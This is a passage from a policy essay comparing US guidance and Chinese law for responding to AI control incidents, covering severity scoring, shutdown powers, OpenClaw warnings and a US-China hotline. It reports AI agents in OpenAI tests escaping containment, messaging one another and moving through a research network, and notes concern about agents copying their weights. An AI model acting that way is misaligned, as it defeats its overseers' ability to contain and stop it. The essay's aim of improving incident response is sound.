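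| Recover | Checking and strengthening containment before agents resume | OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and an agent got out the next day |
| Report | Coordinating with affected parties; notifying government; informing the public | Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police about the false tip |

Much of the technical advice is ordinary good security, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and sending its network traffic through a monitored gateway. But the agencies also tell laboratories to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A laboratory that expects this would not rebuild a service after a break-in and let the same tests resume a day later without extra monitoring. The guidance pays particular attention to any way an agent could copy model weights or run a model unsupervised, since either could turn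 a control incident into a loss of control.

Laboratories should set clear indicators, criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near-misses. The agencies suggest that severity could depend on what the agent did and how much it affected systems inside or outside the company. On 27 June, those two factors would have produced different scores. OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages and moving through its research network, which was serious, but they had done no known damage, so the impact was small. A company that averaged the two scores would have rated the incident as moderate and might have let the run continue, while one that used the higher score would have stopped it. Laboratories should use the higher score, because impact is what responders know least about in the first hour.

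A common scale would help outsiders too. If every laboratory used the same five levels, an official who received a call about a "level 4" would know immediately whom to alert. Each laboratory now sets its own levels, so the official would first have to ask what the number means.

The one-sentence advice on drills recommends rehearsing detection, response, recovery and reporting, which is more than most company exercises cover. A drill that includes reporting should end with someone telephoning the government, which would test both sides. The advice doesn't specify how often to hold drills or who should attend. CISA could fill the gap by offering to take part, as it did in its 2024 exercise with OpenAI and Microsoft, but this time without telling the duty staff the date.

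Under the guidance on shutdown, laboratories should write a control policy that matches defined scenarios with planned responses, and automate its enforcement. They should also build the means to block, contain or end an agent's activity quickly. This is effectively a playbook, and OpenAI's 30-minute rule would fit in it.

Another, easily overlooked recommendation is that laboratories should have a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Hugging Face could have used one in July, provided that it led to people who could search the test logs, not to a customer service queue.

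Notifying the government is the ninth practice, after coordination with affected parties. This is the right order if the victim can still stop the damage. Both practices are in the last stage, but the agencies probably did not mean that the calls can wait until the laboratory has recovered, since they want companies to use the practices throughout an incident. Because a reader might misunderstand the placement, a laboratory's own plan should put the first call near the top.

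The summary of the practices includes the instruction "Notify Government" but doesn't name a lead agency. Joint authorship doesn't settle which agency leads, either. The guidance is voluntary, so it can't give any of the three agencies the power to order a shutdown.

The US government has other laws available, such as the export law it used against two Anthropic models in June. Those models had foreign users, but officials would find it harder to apply an export law to an internal test in which nobody meant to send the model anywhere. The kill-switch bill would give the shutdown power to CISA, which is not on the US AI task force.

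### China's emergency system

China built its current emergency system after the SARS epidemic of 2003. Officials call the framework "One Plan, Three Systems". The "plan" is a large set of plans for different levels of government and types of disaster. The three systems are the institutions that take charge, the mechanisms they use to work together, and the laws that give them authority.

China's Emergency Response Law, adopted in 2007 and revised in 2024, provides much of that authority. Local governments usually act first, and higher levels take over as an emergency grows. Officials can close sites, restrict movement and requisition equipment. The law divides emergency management into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. These stages resemble those of the American practices, as expected, because most emergency plans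 cover the periods before, during and after an emergency.

China recently added AI to its emergency planning. A national emergency plan from February 2025 listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention by the public, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. That April, President Xi Jinping called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI safe and controllable. For large cyber incidents, a 2017 plan puts the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, in charge of coordination. The regulator would probably lead in an AI emergency that began as a hacking incident, but a disaster involving factories or power stations could bring in several other ministries.

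The most detailed AI document comes from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. In September 2025 it issued emergency response guidelines for companies that provide generative AI services. The guidelines sort security incidents into ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and grade them on four levels of severity. They recommend automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, and set out steps for each of the law's four phases. Because every company can use the same four levels, a Chinese official would have a better idea of what a company's report means than an American official would.

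China has a strong general law, but the AI guidelines that accompany it, like the American practices, are not binding. The contrast between a voluntary American system and a statutory Chinese one is therefore weaker than it first appears.

| Measure | Status | What it requires or recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency Response Law | Binding | Government preparation, warning, response and recovery |
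| Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Binding | Registration and security assessment of services that could influence the public |
| Basic security requirements for generative AI (2025) | Recommended standard | Tests before release, monitoring after it, and ways to respond quickly |
| TC260 emergency guidelines (2025) | Guidance | Ten categories of incident, four severity levels, steps for each phase |
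| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, updated 2025) | Guidance | Grading of risks; preventing loss of control as a principle |
| Compulsory frontier safety policies | Proposal | Tests for catastrophic risks, with safeguards agreed in advance |

China's binding AI rules were mostly written for services that the public can use, and they mainly cover content. Regulators check, for example, that a chatbot upholds "core socialist values". An unreleased agent in a Chinese laboratory's test environment would probably fall outside the registration rules, just as OpenAI's research model may have fallen outside the European reporting duty. If the agent broke into another company, China's general rules on cyber incidents would be more useful. Since November 2025 they have required network operators to report larger incidents within four hours, or one hour if critical infrastructure is involved, compared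 with 15 days in California. The reports go to regulators with the power to act on them.

### What the Chinese researchers propose

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, whose contributors mostly work at Chinese universities, recommends that regulators require developers to test for catastrophic risks and maintain a frontier safety policy. Anthropic and OpenAI publish such policies, which are built around capability thresholds. The paper cites Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to weaken its promise to pause as a reason to put these policies into law.

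They describe their interest as closer to fire-resistant building codes than to fire escapes. Their main proposal therefore strengthens the first two phases of the law, prevention and monitoring, and does less for responders. But they also list measures, spread over all four phases, that would help responders more directly:

- dedicated lines between developers and the authorities, set up before an incident;
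- computing providers and officials watching together for copies of a model that are spreading without permission;
- suspension of the model, or of the hardware it needs, once an emergency begins;
- outside experts, vetted beforehand, whom a company can call in to help;
- reviews afterwards that look for failures without punishing the people involved, and regular tabletop exercises based on past incidents and near-misses.

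The second item is the most interesting, because cloud providers seldom have a defined role in Western plans. China might also find it easier to arrange, since the state already has close relationships with the companies that run its data centres. The last item may be harder, because few local officials will voluntarily report their own mistakes if they expect a superior to use the report against them.

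Chinese developers' own preparations are hard to judge from outside. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024, promising timely action on security flaws and other risks. But a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of any risk evaluation. None of the three Chinese companies that signed an international pledge in Seoul in 2024 had published the safety framework they promised. Five of the 17 signatories from other countries hadn't published theirs either.

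### Evidence of use

The best public test of China's arrangements so far is the spread of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that became popular with Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. China's national CERT warned that OpenClaw could misinterpret an instruction and delete emails or important business data. The industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database about the agent's "blurred trust boundaries" and ability to act continuously without supervision. Central regulators then restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. An industry alliance advised organisations to monitor agents in real time and shut down anything abnormal immediately.

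*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes the regulators as moving swiftly, and several bodies gave compatible advice. But they were only issuing warnings and telling organisations they already controlled to stop using a product, which is about the easiest order a government can give. Nobody had to find an agent that was breaking into other people's computers, decide which machines to disconnect or overrule a company that disagreed, so the episode did not test whether the regulators could take command in an emergency.

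The law has had much harder tests in other fields, which show what might go wrong. In January 2020 the mayor of Wuhan told state television that, as a local official, he had needed authorisation before disclosing information about the new coronavirus. China had an emergency law and a plan, but its clear hierarchy was part of the problem. The local government could mobilise thousands of people once Beijing had decided, but in the early weeks it lacked the authority, or the nerve, to speak publicly before Beijing did. An AI laboratory in Hangzhou that discovers a loose agent on a Saturday could be in the same position.

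The American and Chinese systems are therefore weak at different points.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who would probably lead | Unclear: Clayton's task force, CISA or the FBI | The internet regulator for a cyber incident; the central government for a national disaster |
| Power to stop a model | Borrowed from laws written for other purposes | Broad powers under general emergency law |
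| Severity levels | Each laboratory sets its own | Four levels in national guidance |
| What outsiders know | A great deal about a few incidents | A great deal about the rules, little about incidents |
| Most likely delay | Deciding who may give an order | Getting permission to report bad news |

If officials already knew that an agent was loose and where it was running, China's system would probably stop it sooner than the American one. The American system may be better at uncovering those facts, because companies, victims, journalists and outside researchers publish what they learn. OpenAI's account of its failures was incomplete, but no Chinese developer appears to have published anything comparable. Neither advantage is permanent, because Congress could give an American official the power to order a shutdown, and China could promise not to punish people who report early.

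### A line between Washington and Beijing

A model that escapes from an American laboratory could end up on rented machines in China, or the reverse. The laboratory could not order a foreign cloud provider to disconnect those machines, and its own government could only ask. All four groups in RAND's tabletop exercise wished that officials had set up a communication channel with China before the crisis.

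The United States and China may now have a channel for AI incidents. The United States announced it, along with a regular AI dialogue, after a summit in September 2026, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. No public account appears to identify which office would answer on either side, what kinds of incident would justify a call, or whether anyone is on duty at night. Some of these details may have been settled privately, and there are good reasons to keep the telephone numbers secret. But a laboratory that needs the channel would at least have to know which American official can use it.

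The two governments have left other agreements vague. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America, so a duty officer can't look it up.

Earlier channels were more specific. When Presidents Obama and Xi agreed on a hotline for cybercrime cases in 2015, the White House's public summary named the American departments and Chinese ministries that would take part. The United States and Russia had gone further in 2013, setting up three links for cyber incidents: one between their computer emergency response teams for technical information, one through the centres that already exchanged nuclear notifications around the clock, and a voice line between senior officials. The Obama administration used the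 link through the nuclear centres in October 2016 to warn Russia about interference in the presidential election.

The three-part arrangement would suit AI incidents well. If copies of a model were running on a Chinese provider's machines, most of the work would be technical. Someone in Washington would send the account names and internet addresses, and someone in Beijing would have the machines disconnected and their contents preserved. China's national CERT is an obvious candidate for the Beijing role because it already handles foreign reports of cyberattacks and issued the warnings about OpenClaw. CISA is the natural US counterpart, which is another reason to bring CISA into the task force. Presidents or their advisers would need to talk only if the technical staff disagreed or one side suspected an attack.

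Clayton would be an awkward choice to answer the technical line. Chinese officials might hesitate to tell the head of American intelligence that they had lost control of a model, because doing so would also reveal what the model could do and which computers it had reached. American officials would feel the same about telling China's Ministry of State Security.

A well-designed channel can still fail if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs and China declined. The best protection is to make calls routine, so that answering one commits neither side to anything. Operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow have exchanged test messages every hour since 1963.
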